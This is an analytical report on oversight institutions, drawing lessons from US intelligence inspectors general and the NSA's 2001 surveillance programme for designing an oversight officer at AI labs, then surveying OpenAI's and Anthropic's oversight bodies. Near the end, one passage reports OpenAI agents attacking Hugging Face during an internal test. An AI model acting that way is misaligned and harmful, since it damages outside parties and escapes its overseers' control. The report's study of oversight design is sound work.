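Google said in March 2019 that nobody was working on Dragonfly, and in July its vice president of public policy, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it. The first staff letter had asked for a new review process that included ordinary employees as well as executives. According to AIWI, the case led to no change in policy or law.

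## Inspectors general in US intelligence agencies

An inspector general audits and investigates a US government agency from inside it, and has the right to report to both the agency's head and Congress. Google's privacy reviewers had no comparable right to take their findings on Dragonfly to the chief executive or the board. The inspectors general of intelligence agencies also have legal access to secret compartments, which makes them the closest existing model for a cross-compartment overseer at an AI lab.

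### The statutes of 1978, 1989 and 2010

The Inspector General Act of 1978 created inspectors general in a dozen federal departments and agencies after scandals over fraud and waste. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress left out the CIA, whose director continued to choose the agency's inspector general.

Congress lost confidence in that arrangement after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. The congressional committees that investigated it reported in 1987 that the CIA's inspector general had missed key facts that other investigators found. They recommended an independent inspector general confirmed by the Senate, and Congress created the post in 1989.

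The Intelligence Authorization Act of 2010 added an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, the group of agencies (now 18) that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. The agencies kept their own inspectors general. Unless another law is named, the clauses below come from the 2010 law as amended, which appears in the U.S. Code section *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*.

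### Appointment and removal

The president must choose a nominee without regard to party, based on integrity, experience in intelligence or national security, and skill in a field such as accounting, law or investigations. The president may still nominate one of the Director's aides.

The inspector general works under the Director's "general supervision", but only the president can remove him or her. At least 30 days before the removal, the president must send the congressional intelligence committees a written explanation with "detailed and case-specific reasons". The committees get no vote, and the law doesn't limit the reasons the president can give. In practice, the protection is a month's delay in which the committees can question the decision and the inspector general can finish urgent work.

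Amendments passed in 2022 make it harder to sideline an inspector general during that month. The president can't put the inspector general on leave without formally finding that his or her presence poses a threat of a kind defined in civil-service law. When the post falls vacant, the deputy takes over. The president can choose a different temporary replacement only from the staff of an inspector general's office and must explain the choice to Congress 30 days ahead, so a political aide can't take over on the day of a dismissal.

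### Access to people and records

The inspector general may question any employee or contractor of an intelligence agency and has direct access to all records on the programmes that the Director is responsible for. The level of classification or compartmentation "shall not, in and of itself" justify a refusal, so a project's leader can't deny access just because the inspector general hasn't been read into the project. An agency could still give another reason for refusing.

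If an employee or contractor refuses to cooperate, the Director, not the inspector general, can dismiss the employee or end the contract. The inspector general can subpoena records from a private company and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but can't subpoena an intelligence agency. If an agency withholds important documents and every other approach has failed, the inspector general must immediately tell the congressional committees. The inspector general must also certify twice a year whether access has been full and direct.

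Under these rules, Congress learns of a refusal, but the refusal can continue. At the Department of Education, which comes under the 1978 Act, the acting inspector general René Rocque wrote to House committees on 23 May 2025 that the department was denying her documents and staff interviews. President Trump removed her on 4 June, according to *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. The timing doesn't prove that he removed her because of the letter, but other inspectors general will have noticed it.

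The 2010 law also includes rules to prevent leaks. The inspector general must meet the intelligence community's security standards, hire only staff with suitable clearances, and keep intelligence sources and methods out of reports as far as possible. But the inspector general has the final say only over the office's hiring, not over security decisions made elsewhere, so an outside official could keep out an unwelcome investigator by withholding a clearance.

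### The Director's power to stop an inquiry

The Director may prohibit the inspector general from beginning, continuing or finishing any inquiry if this is "necessary to protect vital national security interests". The CIA's director has the same power over the CIA's inspector general, and the CIA's section of the U.S. Code extends that power to subpoenas.

The Director of National Intelligence has seven days after using this power to send the intelligence committees a statement of reasons. The Director must tell the inspector general about the statement and, if secrecy allows, provide a copy. The inspector general may then send the committees comments on it. The power is a poor way to hide something because using it alerts the committees to an inquiry they might not have known about.

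To stop an inquiry, an agency head also has to know that it exists. According to Pasternak, in February 2026 the general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security asked the department's inspector general for a list of ongoing audits and investigations, and suggested that the secretary could shut them down. If a lab gives its chief executive the power to stop inquiries, it should let the oversight officer keep them confidential until the findings are ready.

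### Reports to the Director and to Congress

Most reports reach Congress through the Director. The inspector general writes a summary every six months, and the Director has 30 days to send it to Congress and may add comments. The inspector general must report a particularly serious problem to the Director at once, and the Director has seven days to forward the report to Congress.

The inspector general must report directly to the committees in some cases, such as an unresolved dispute with the Director, an inquiry focused on a senior official, or a failure to obtain important documents. In each of these cases, the Director might have a reason to delay or soften the report.

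The law has a separate procedure for employees who want to tell Congress about an "urgent concern". An urgent concern is a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a lie to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal against someone who reported one of these matters. Nobody can go to court to challenge how the Director or the inspector general handles a complaint, so the procedure depends heavily on its deadlines.

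| Event | What must happen next | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An employee reports an urgent concern | The inspector general decides whether it appears credible | 14 days |
| The inspector general finds it credible | The Director forwards it to the committees | 7 days |
| The inspector general doesn't find it credible, and the employee wants to contact the committees directly | The Director gives instructions for doing so securely | None |

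The inspector general also has some protection against a Director who tries to underfund the office. The Director proposes the office's funding, but Congress also sees the amount the inspector general requested and any comment that the proposal would substantially inhibit the office's work. The office has its own lawyer, so it doesn't have to rely on the Director's general counsel to interpret its powers.

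### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee submitted a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, alleging that President Trump was using his office to seek foreign help in the 2020 election. In a phone call on 25 July, Trump had asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a leading candidate to run against him, and Biden's son.

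Atkinson found the complaint credible, judged it an urgent concern, and sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire should have forwarded it within seven days. Instead, he consulted the White House and the Justice Department. On 3 September the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, concluded that he didn't have to forward it.

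The dispute was over the definition of an urgent concern, which at that time had to involve an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that a president's diplomatic call was not such an activity. Atkinson replied that the Director's responsibilities included protecting elections from foreign interference. The office's reading was defensible, but accepting it meant that the official who had to deliver the complaint could also decide, with help from the president's lawyers, whether it qualified.

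Atkinson told the House and Senate intelligence committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, but didn't reveal its contents. The employee had no clear way to contact the committees directly, because the law allowed that only if the inspector general hadn't found the complaint credible or hadn't passed it on accurately. The House committee issued a subpoena, the press learned of the dispute, and the administration gave Congress the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the employee filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

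Atkinson's notice worked even though it left out the substance, because the committee that received it had subpoena power and a majority that wanted to use it. A committee led by the president's party might have waited.

On 3 April 2020 Trump notified Congress that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days, saying that he no longer had full confidence in him. He also put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Atkinson couldn't work during the notice period. The next day Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job and had taken a fake report to Congress. Atkinson said it was hard not to think that he had lost his post for carrying out his legal duties.

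Congress responded in 2022 by restricting leave and giving the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It also widened the definition to cover intelligence activities anywhere in the federal government that are a matter of national security. According to Law & Crime, a federal judge later linked the new requirement for detailed reasons to Trump's first-term dismissals, for which he had cited only a "loss of confidence".

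### The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next well-known complaint was held up at the step that has no deadline. In May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. Tamara Johnson, a career official and then the acting inspector general, first decided that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true. Bertrand (2026) reports in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that Johnson concluded on 9 June that the first allegation didn't appear credible and that she couldn't assess the second.

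The employee then chose to contact the committees directly and needed Gabbard's instructions for doing so securely. The inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least once a month. Gabbard gave final approval to share the material on 30 January 2026, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*, and a small group of congressional leaders saw the complaint a few days later. Her general counsel then warned the employee's lawyer that he could face criminal charges if he briefed lawmakers himself and revealed classified material, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

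By then the inspector general was Christopher Fox, a former adviser to Gabbard whom the Senate had confirmed in October 2025. He blamed the delay on complicated classification questions, a 43-day government shutdown and personnel changes. He also wrote that he would probably not have considered the matter an urgent concern. The Republican chairman of the House committee accepted the two inspectors general's doubts about the complaint, while senior Democrats on both committees objected to the delay.

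The complaint may have been weak, since a career official had doubted its main allegation before Fox arrived. But a strong complaint could have faced the same delay, because the person accused controlled the only permitted way to deliver it. An AI lab could avoid this problem by setting up a secure channel between its oversight officer and the board before anyone needs it.

### The dismissals of January 2025

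On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities". Congress received no advance notice or detailed reasons. The agencies then cut off the inspectors general's access to devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that eight of the dismissed officials filed in February.

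The first-named plaintiff, Robert Storch, had been inspector general of the Defense Department. Under the U.S. Code, employees of the NSA and three other intelligence agencies within the department can take urgent concerns to its inspector general.

In a ruling on 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the plaintiffs, Government Executive (2025) reported. To get their jobs back, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another ordinary remedy couldn't repair. Reyes held that losing 30 days in office didn't qualify, and pointed out that the president could reinstate them, give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. She put the remaining questions, including back pay, on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss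 members of the Federal Trade Commission.

The Supreme Court sided with the president on 29 June 2026. In July, Reyes told both sides in the inspectors general's case to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The inspectors general had still not won reinstatement or back pay a year and a half after their dismissal.

Trump has often chosen replacement inspectors general from his own administration. Pasternak cites a Government Executive count that found six of the first eight had held political or policy jobs under him. At least three, including Fox, had worked for the head of the agency they now inspect. In October 2025, more than three-quarters of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant. By early 2026, total staff across the inspector general offices had fallen about 12% from the 2024 level.

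Inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than they did, on average, in the same months of 2020 to 2024 (Katz and Alms, *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, 2026). Smaller staffs probably account for some of the drop. The figures don't cover the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community, whose work is mostly classified.

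### The case for presidential control and its critics

The Justice Department's first argument was that the wording of the Inspector General Act lets the president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions". The duty to notify Congress is in a separate sentence with "no grammatical connection" to that power, according to the government's brief, quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. This argument is hard to accept, because a duty to notify Congress 30 days before a removal has little purpose if the president can ignore it.

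The constitutional argument is stronger. Article II gives the executive power to one person, the president, who answers to voters for how officials use it. If the president can't dismiss an official, voters can't hold anyone responsible for what that official does. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Slaughter* by six votes to three. "Subordinates who exercise the President’s power are subject to removal by him," the majority wrote, as quoted by Texas Standard.

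Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, made a similar case against his dismissed colleagues in *Storch et al. v. Hegseth et al. Amicus Brief* (Soskin, 2025). He argued that presidents can almost always dismiss officials at will and that the narrow exceptions don't cover inspectors general.

*Slaughter* doesn't settle the matter. The Federal Trade Commission makes binding rules and sues companies, whereas an inspector general mainly investigates the government and recommends changes. The Court had earlier recognised an exception for "inferior officers", who work under another official, if they have limited duties and no policymaking authority. Inspectors general arguably fit that description. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court left open how its ruling affects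 inferior officers. The inspector general laws also restrict a president less than the rule that the Court struck down, which allowed dismissal only for specified causes. Under these laws, a president can dismiss an inspector general for any reason, as long as the president sends that reason to Congress in writing.

Critics of the dismissals argue that the remaining inspectors general have a reason to avoid findings that would anger the president, because they could lose their jobs overnight. They cite Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, who warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze were weakening controls on humanitarian aid. Trump dismissed him the next day. Mark Lee Greenblatt, one of the 17 dismissed in January and a former chair of the inspectors general's council, called the January dismissals unlawful and deeply troubling. Greenblatt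 (2025), in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, welcomed the judge's finding that the dismissals broke the law.

The critics have the better argument about notice, because the 30-day rule leaves the president in control and only requires him to explain a removal first. The president's defenders are right that an investigator who knows an agency's secrets and answers to nobody would be dangerous, but the rule does not create one. It is less clear that notice achieves much, since Trump observed the rule with Atkinson and still removed him.

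### An inspector general at an AI lab

A lab could reproduce much of the 2010 law through its corporate charter, board rules and staff contracts. The design below goes further than ordinary corporate internal audit, which usually has no reporting line outside the company.

| Feature of the law | Possible version at a lab | What the lab's version lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The president nominates and the Senate confirms | Directors who aren't executives nominate, and an outside body must agree | Public hearings |
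| Only the president can remove, with 30 days' notice and reasons | Only those directors can remove, after sending the outside body their reasons 30 days ahead | A statute that the lab can't repeal |
| Compartments alone can't justify a refusal | Every project's rules admit the officer, and every employment contract requires cooperation | Subpoenas to suppliers and former staff |
| The Director can stop an inquiry but must tell Congress | The chief executive can ask the board to pause one, and the outside body gets the request | A legal duty to report the pause |
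| Urgent concerns have deadlines of 14 and 7 days | The same deadlines, with the officer's decision final | The federal ban on reprisals |
| Congress sees the inspector general's budget request | The outside body sees the officer's request and the amount granted | Congress's power to provide the money |

The outside body in the table has to fill the roles of both the Senate and Congress. It might be a regulator, or a trust whose members own no shares in the company. Its consent to the appointment would mean little if the chief executive had chosen its members. Even an independent body can approve a poor candidate, as critics say the Senate did with Fox. The lab should therefore also bar anyone who has worked closely with the chief executive in, say, the past five years, although the federal law has no such rule.

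A board of directors is a weaker overseer than Congress. Its members may all owe their seats to the same shareholders, and none has an opposition party's motive to find fault. In the Gabbard case, Democrats controlled neither committee but still saw the complaint and publicly protested the delay. A lab could come closer to this by letting a regulator or an outside trust appoint one director with a right to receive every report the officer writes, though that director would be one more person who could leak.

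Criminal penalties are the hardest part of the inspector general system for an AI lab to copy. It is a crime for a federal employee to knowingly lie to an inspector general about something important or to give classified information to a newspaper. An engineer who lies to a lab's oversight officer usually risks only dismissal. If an engineer tells a newspaper about a secret model, the lab can sue for breach of contract, but a prosecution for stealing trade secrets would be uncertain.

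The lab's chief executive could sign an annual statement to a federal agency that the officer had full access to every compartment. Knowingly making an important false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so the chief executive would risk criminal penalties by lying. Similarly, the chief executives of companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to certify their financial reports since 2002, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. A lab would need an agency willing to receive its statement, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to make every lab file one.

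The argument from presidential control does not apply to a company, because no constitution gives a chief executive sole control over the staff. Within the limits of corporate law, a board can therefore protect its oversight officer more firmly than Congress can protect an inspector general. For example, it could allow removal only for proven misconduct and let an arbitrator decide whether the proof was sufficient.

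That protection would still be hard to enforce after a dismissal. Courts seldom order a company to take back a senior employee, so a wrongly dismissed officer would probably receive money rather than the job back. The lab should therefore make the removal itself hard to carry out. In January 2025, agencies could lock out their inspectors general within hours because the agencies controlled account and building access. At a lab, the officer's accounts and building pass should keep working until the outside body confirms that the 30 days are over.

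A company also can't bind its owners the way Congress binds an agency. If the officer's protection is only a board policy, the board can repeal it at its next meeting. The protection would last longer if it were written into the charter and any change required the outside body's consent. Without such a clause, a founder with most of the votes could replace the directors, rewrite the policy and dismiss the officer without breaking any rules.

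## The NSA inspector general and the secret surveillance programme of 2001

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and has its own inspector general. For ten months from October 2001, the White House kept the inspector general out of the agency's most sensitive new work, the President's Surveillance Program (cover name Stellar Wind). The rule that compartmentation alone can't justify denying an inspector general access dates from 2010, and Congress wrote it for a different office.

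Most of what the public knows about the programme comes from two official histories. Congress ordered a review in 2008, and the Inspectors General of the Department of Justice, Department of Defense, CIA, NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) interviewed about 200 people for a classified joint report. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) drafted its own history for the same review. Several central figures refused interviews or didn't reply, so the White House's reasons are known mostly from other people's accounts.

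### Who knew, and when

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required the NSA to get a special court's approval before intercepting communications on a wire inside the United States. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect, without the court's approval, the content of suspected terrorists' international calls and emails, as well as bulk metadata (records of who contacted whom and when). Bush renewed the order every 30 to 60 days for more than five years.

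David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer, wrote the order. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, said he advised Addington on technical matters and that nobody else from the NSA helped draft it. Hayden kept the order in his safe, and even the manager who approved targets for interception was not allowed to read it.

The group admitted to the programme still grew quickly. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, it included about 90 NSA employees within a week, over 190 people within 30 days and over 500 by June 2002. Hayden could admit operational staff himself, and later let the programme's manager do so. But he needed White House approval to admit members of Congress, judges and the inspector general, so the people who might object were generally admitted later.

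| Date | Who learned of the programme |
| --- | --- |
| 4 October 2001 | Attorney General John Ashcroft and the NSA's general counsel |
| 25 October 2001 | Four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees |
| 31 January 2002 | The surveillance court's presiding judge |
| August 2002 | The NSA's inspector general |
| About May 2003 | Patrick Philbin, the second Justice Department lawyer to analyse the programme's legality |
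| 17 November 2003 | Jack Goldsmith, head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel |
| Early 2004 | James Comey, the deputy attorney general |
| Mid-2004 | The first Justice Department lawyers responsible for terrorism prosecutions |
| January 2006 | The surveillance court's other judges |

By January 2007 the total had reached 3,033, of whom 1,936 worked at the NSA and only 64 at the Justice Department.

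### The reasons for keeping the inspector general out

The NSA's general counsel at the time said that Bush would not allow the inspector general to be briefed before August 2002. Hayden didn't remember why, but thought a briefing would have been inappropriate before operations had settled down and while nobody knew how long the programme would last. The inspector general, who had taken the job only in April 2002, suggested that officials may not have wanted to brief a newcomer or the acting inspector general before him. emptywheel's blog post *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, which identifies him as Joel Brenner, objects that this doesn't explain why he wasn't briefed during his first four months.

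Hayden's reason makes sense for the first few weeks, when the order was due to lapse after 30 days, but less so for the following spring, after several renewals. Fear of a leak doesn't explain much either, since one more person would hardly have added to the risk from 500. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, told the five inspectors general that the attorney general's approval would be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever reviewed the programme. That suggests the White House expected scrutiny and preferred to have it later.

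By August 2002, NSA director Hayden and his general counsel wanted permanent oversight of the programme. Hayden recalled having to "make a case" to the White House for giving the inspector general access to it.

The programme left traces outside its compartment. The NSA ordered 50 computer servers to hold the data, and a vendor diverted them from other customers and delivered them under police escort on 13 October 2001. The Director of Central Intelligence also gave the agency $25 million in initial funding. Someone who routinely compared large purchases with known projects might have asked what the servers were for.

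James A. Baker, who ran the Justice Department office that submitted surveillance applications to the court, came across "strange, unattributed" language that pointed to a secret programme. Officials briefed him on the programme only after he found this language.

### One lawyer's analysis

Until May 2003, Baker, Ashcroft and John Yoo were the only Justice Department officials cleared for the programme. Yoo worked in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the White House never cleared his supervisor there, Jay Bybee. It also did not clear the deputy attorney general, Larry Thompson, although Ashcroft had asked it to.

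Ashcroft certified the programme's legality on the day he learned of it. Four weeks later, Yoo issued his first opinion on the actual programme, in which he acknowledged that secrecy and time pressure had prevented the usual editing and review. The NSA's lawyers also thought the programme was legal, but they didn't formally document their reasoning.

For 19 months, Yoo was the only lawyer in his office working on the legal analysis. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to order warrantless searches for national security, and he assumed that the law did not expressly cover wartime operations. Philbin, who replaced him as Ashcroft's adviser, found a serious omission within about three months. Yoo had overlooked a section that permits surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, so Congress had evidently considered wartime and set a limit.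 Philbin told Ashcroft in August 2003 that the analysis had problems.

Philbin advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the programme while he wrote a new analysis, because he thought the existing legal conclusions were probably still right. He also pressed for Goldsmith to be admitted to the programme, and Addington made him justify the request. When Goldsmith in turn asked for Comey to be admitted, Addington and Gonzales "bristled", according to his notes. The lawyers eventually found a second fault. Yoo's memos did not accurately describe what the NSA was collecting, so they could not support the programme however good their legal reasoning was.

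The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate". He concluded that the White House's restrictions had undermined the department's ability to give the president the best available advice. He also concluded that it was Ashcroft's responsibility to seek more help, but couldn't establish how hard Ashcroft had tried because Ashcroft declined to be interviewed.

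The restrictions also caused practical problems. Baker had to ask his staff to change court applications without telling them why. No terrorism prosecutor could advise on whether defendants were entitled to see evidence from the programme, and the inspector general recommended that the department consider re-examining past cases. Too few working-level CIA analysts had access for the agency to make full use of the intelligence.

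### The confrontation of March 2004

By early March 2004, Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had concluded that part of the programme lacked legal support. The government blacked out the details when it released the joint report, but the NSA Office of the Inspector General identifies the disputed part as the bulk collection of Internet metadata. Ashcroft agreed with their concerns over lunch with Comey on 4 March. He fell ill three hours later, and Comey became acting attorney general. (The joint report dates Comey's own admission to 12 March, which is hard to reconcile with this lunch.)

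The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. The evening before, Bush sent Gonzales and his chief of staff, Andrew Card, to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft, who was in intensive care after surgery, restated the objections and pointed to Comey as the person now in charge. Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales certifying it instead.

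Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, considered resigning, and Mueller drafted a resignation letter. On 12 March, Comey took the objections to Bush. Comey thought Bush hadn't been fully informed of them, although Bush's staff had known about them for weeks. The restrictions had let a few advisers control what information reached the president as well as his critics. On 19 March, Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect Internet metadata in bulk, and the agency stopped collecting it a week later.

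In May, Goldsmith completed an opinion that supported the programme as it then operated, based on Congress's authorisation of military force against al-Qaeda. In July, the surveillance court allowed the NSA to resume bulk collection of Internet metadata, but limited which data links it could use and how many people could see the data. The government could therefore get most of what it wanted through a process that more people could check. Before that, it had collected the metadata for almost two and a half years under legal opinions that the office responsible for them would no longer defend.

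### What the inspector general found inside

According to the five inspectors general, the NSA's inspector general conducted three investigations and ten reviews of the programme. His office found no intentional misuse, but it found that secrecy had caused some violations and hidden others.

NSA staff had unknowingly broken the terms of an order they weren't allowed to read. In March 2003, on the inspector general's recommendation, Hayden began sending key managers letters explaining what the order permitted. The inspector general also got the senior people in the compartment to meet monthly about its problems.

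In February 2003 the inspector general's office learned of violations that nobody had reported to the usual overseers, because none of those overseers was cleared to read such a report. The NSA had been sending the President's Intelligence Oversight Board quarterly statements that the agency's director knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what they described. From March 2003 the statements excluded anything disclosed to the president, and the NSA reported violations in separate notices to the White House counsel. The statements were now more accurate, but the counsel's office, which received the notices, was helping to restrict who knew about the programme.

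Later reviews tested the collection itself. In 2005 the office compared the phone numbers and Internet addresses that managers had approved with those the NSA was actually monitoring. Some were still being monitored after analysts had dropped them, and others were being monitored because of typing errors. In 2006 the office checked a random sample of the targets inside the United States and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all such targets had links to al-Qaeda, its associates or international terrorist threats in the country. Only someone with access to the records could have made such careful checks.

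The inspector general did not find the fault that nearly made Comey and Mueller resign. He and the NSA's lawyers thought the order allowed bulk collection of Internet metadata, because in their view the NSA didn't "acquire" a communication until it selected that communication for analysis. He reached this view without reading Yoo's opinion. He and the NSA's deputy general counsel asked for the opinion at a meeting on 8 December 2003, but Addington, who had turned up unexpectedly, refused and said any request had to come from Hayden, who never made one.

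The inspector general called this secrecy "odd" but said it had not impaired his oversight. That is doubtful, given what Philbin and Goldsmith found when they read the opinions. He could check whether the NSA obeyed the president's order, but he was poorly placed to challenge the argument that the order was lawful. An overseer at an AI lab who can inspect a secret project's files also needs to see the documents in which executives justified approving it.

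The inspector general's access didn't prevent a later failure either. The office continued to oversee the collection of telephone records after court orders began to govern it in 2006. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been searching those records daily with a list of phone numbers. Most of the numbers did not meet the court's standard, although the NSA had assured the court that they all did.

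### The leaked draft

The inspectors general gave Congress the joint report on 10 July 2009 and published a separate unclassified summary. Based on the summary, a New York Times article reported that the programme had received too little legal review at the start; the article is quoted in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Speaker Emerita Pelosi's office. The full report was entirely classified, according to the Justice Department inspector general's office. The government released a partly declassified version in April 2015 after the New York Times sued. The American Civil Liberties Union lists a further release, in March 2016, of the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

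The NSA inspector general's account was already public by 2015. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given it to journalists, and The Guardian published the 51-page document, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), in June 2013. Julian Sanchez wrote in Ars Technica that it gave a far more complete picture of the programme's origins than the unclassified summary. The blog emptywheel later noted passages that are readable in the draft but blacked out in the official release.

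The draft was so informative because its authors had collected facts from people who normally handled them separately.

| Subject | What the draft contains | Who handled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Three firms gave access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the country | The unit that dealt with private companies |
| Targets | About 37,664 phone numbers and Internet addresses, 8% of them US targets | Analysts and collection managers |
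| Money | About $146 million over five years | The programme manager and a budget officer |
| Legal dispute | The type of collection that the Justice Department rejected | Lawyers and senior officials |
| Access | The number of cleared people at each agency | Security staff |

Few of the 3,033 people in the compartment would have needed all of this for their work. As a precaution, the document calls the companies A to G, but it also gives the three main firms' shares of international calls (39%, 28% and 14%), which a reader might be able to match with public industry figures.

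An oversight officer at an AI lab would create the same danger by writing a thorough report on all the lab's compartments. But writing nothing is a poor alternative. No one recorded Hayden's early talks with the White House, and his inspector general could not later establish who attended or what they discussed.

The officer could instead write a separate report for each compartment, give the board a short statement of the findings, and store the key to any code names elsewhere. Drafts need the same protection as finished reports. The document that leaked was a working draft that still contained a note to insert an organisation chart.

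The lab could also make directors read the full reports in a secure room, but this would make the reports harder to study. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who became the surveillance court's presiding judge in 2002, could read a letter from Yoo on the programme's legality at the White House but could not keep it for study. The letter essentially repeated his flawed opinion. Directors should at least be able to return to the room as often as they need and bring a lawyer who has permission to read the same report.

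A report can tell a board much of what it needs to know without operational details. In 2002, for example, the sentence "One lawyer has assessed this programme, and his supervisor has not been allowed to read his work" would have alerted any competent director while revealing very little to a foreign intelligence service about how the NSA collected its data.

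## Oversight roles at frontier AI developers and what they can see

US law gives agency inspectors general a right to access compartmented classified programs, but it creates no similar office at AI labs. Each company sets its own rules for who checks its secret work and can change them. Most existing oversight roles evaluate models before release, so the people in them mainly see projects that others submit.

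### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of staff. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on a new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows leadership to reject this advice. The April 2025 version defines leadership as the chief executive or a designee of the chief executive.

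OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He had left it by September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris that the committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. The 2025 framework lets the committee demand reports and information from the company's leaders, and lets the board reverse those leaders' decisions.

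An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 gave Kolter the right to attend the for-profit company's board meetings and to see the safety information its directors receive. He told the Associated Press soon afterwards that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but wouldn't say whether it had ever done so.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee. While at OpenAI, he helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he later founded a research centre that studies whether models threaten their makers. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. A director who says this in public is unlikely to approve a release just to please the chief executive.

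Outsiders cannot easily judge how the committee uses its powers. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), a news report, does not say who made the decision, so the committee may have stopped the release or managers may have done so first.

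Some dangers also arise before release, too early for a power over releases to prevent them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. The committee could ask the board to reverse a decision about an internal test, but only if the committee heard about the test.

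These rules may soon change, because OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In May, the company had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with European and Californian law.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

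Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, the officer approves decisions to train or deploy models, receives staff reports of possible violations, and must promptly tell the board about any violation that poses a material risk of catastrophe. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

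In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. He probably knows more about Anthropic's secret research than any outside director could. But he also helps run that research, so he has to check work he is partly responsible for.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under Anthropic's original plan, it would eventually elect a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their successors. They must receive notice of certain major corporate actions, but their main power is to choose directors rather than to examine projects. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without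 the trustees' consent.

Directors may have the strongest legal right to information of anyone in these oversight roles. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated in Delaware, where a director can inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. It is unclear how far this right covers training logs or model weights. A director also has to know what to ask for, which is difficult if a project appears in the accounts only as a code name.

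### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

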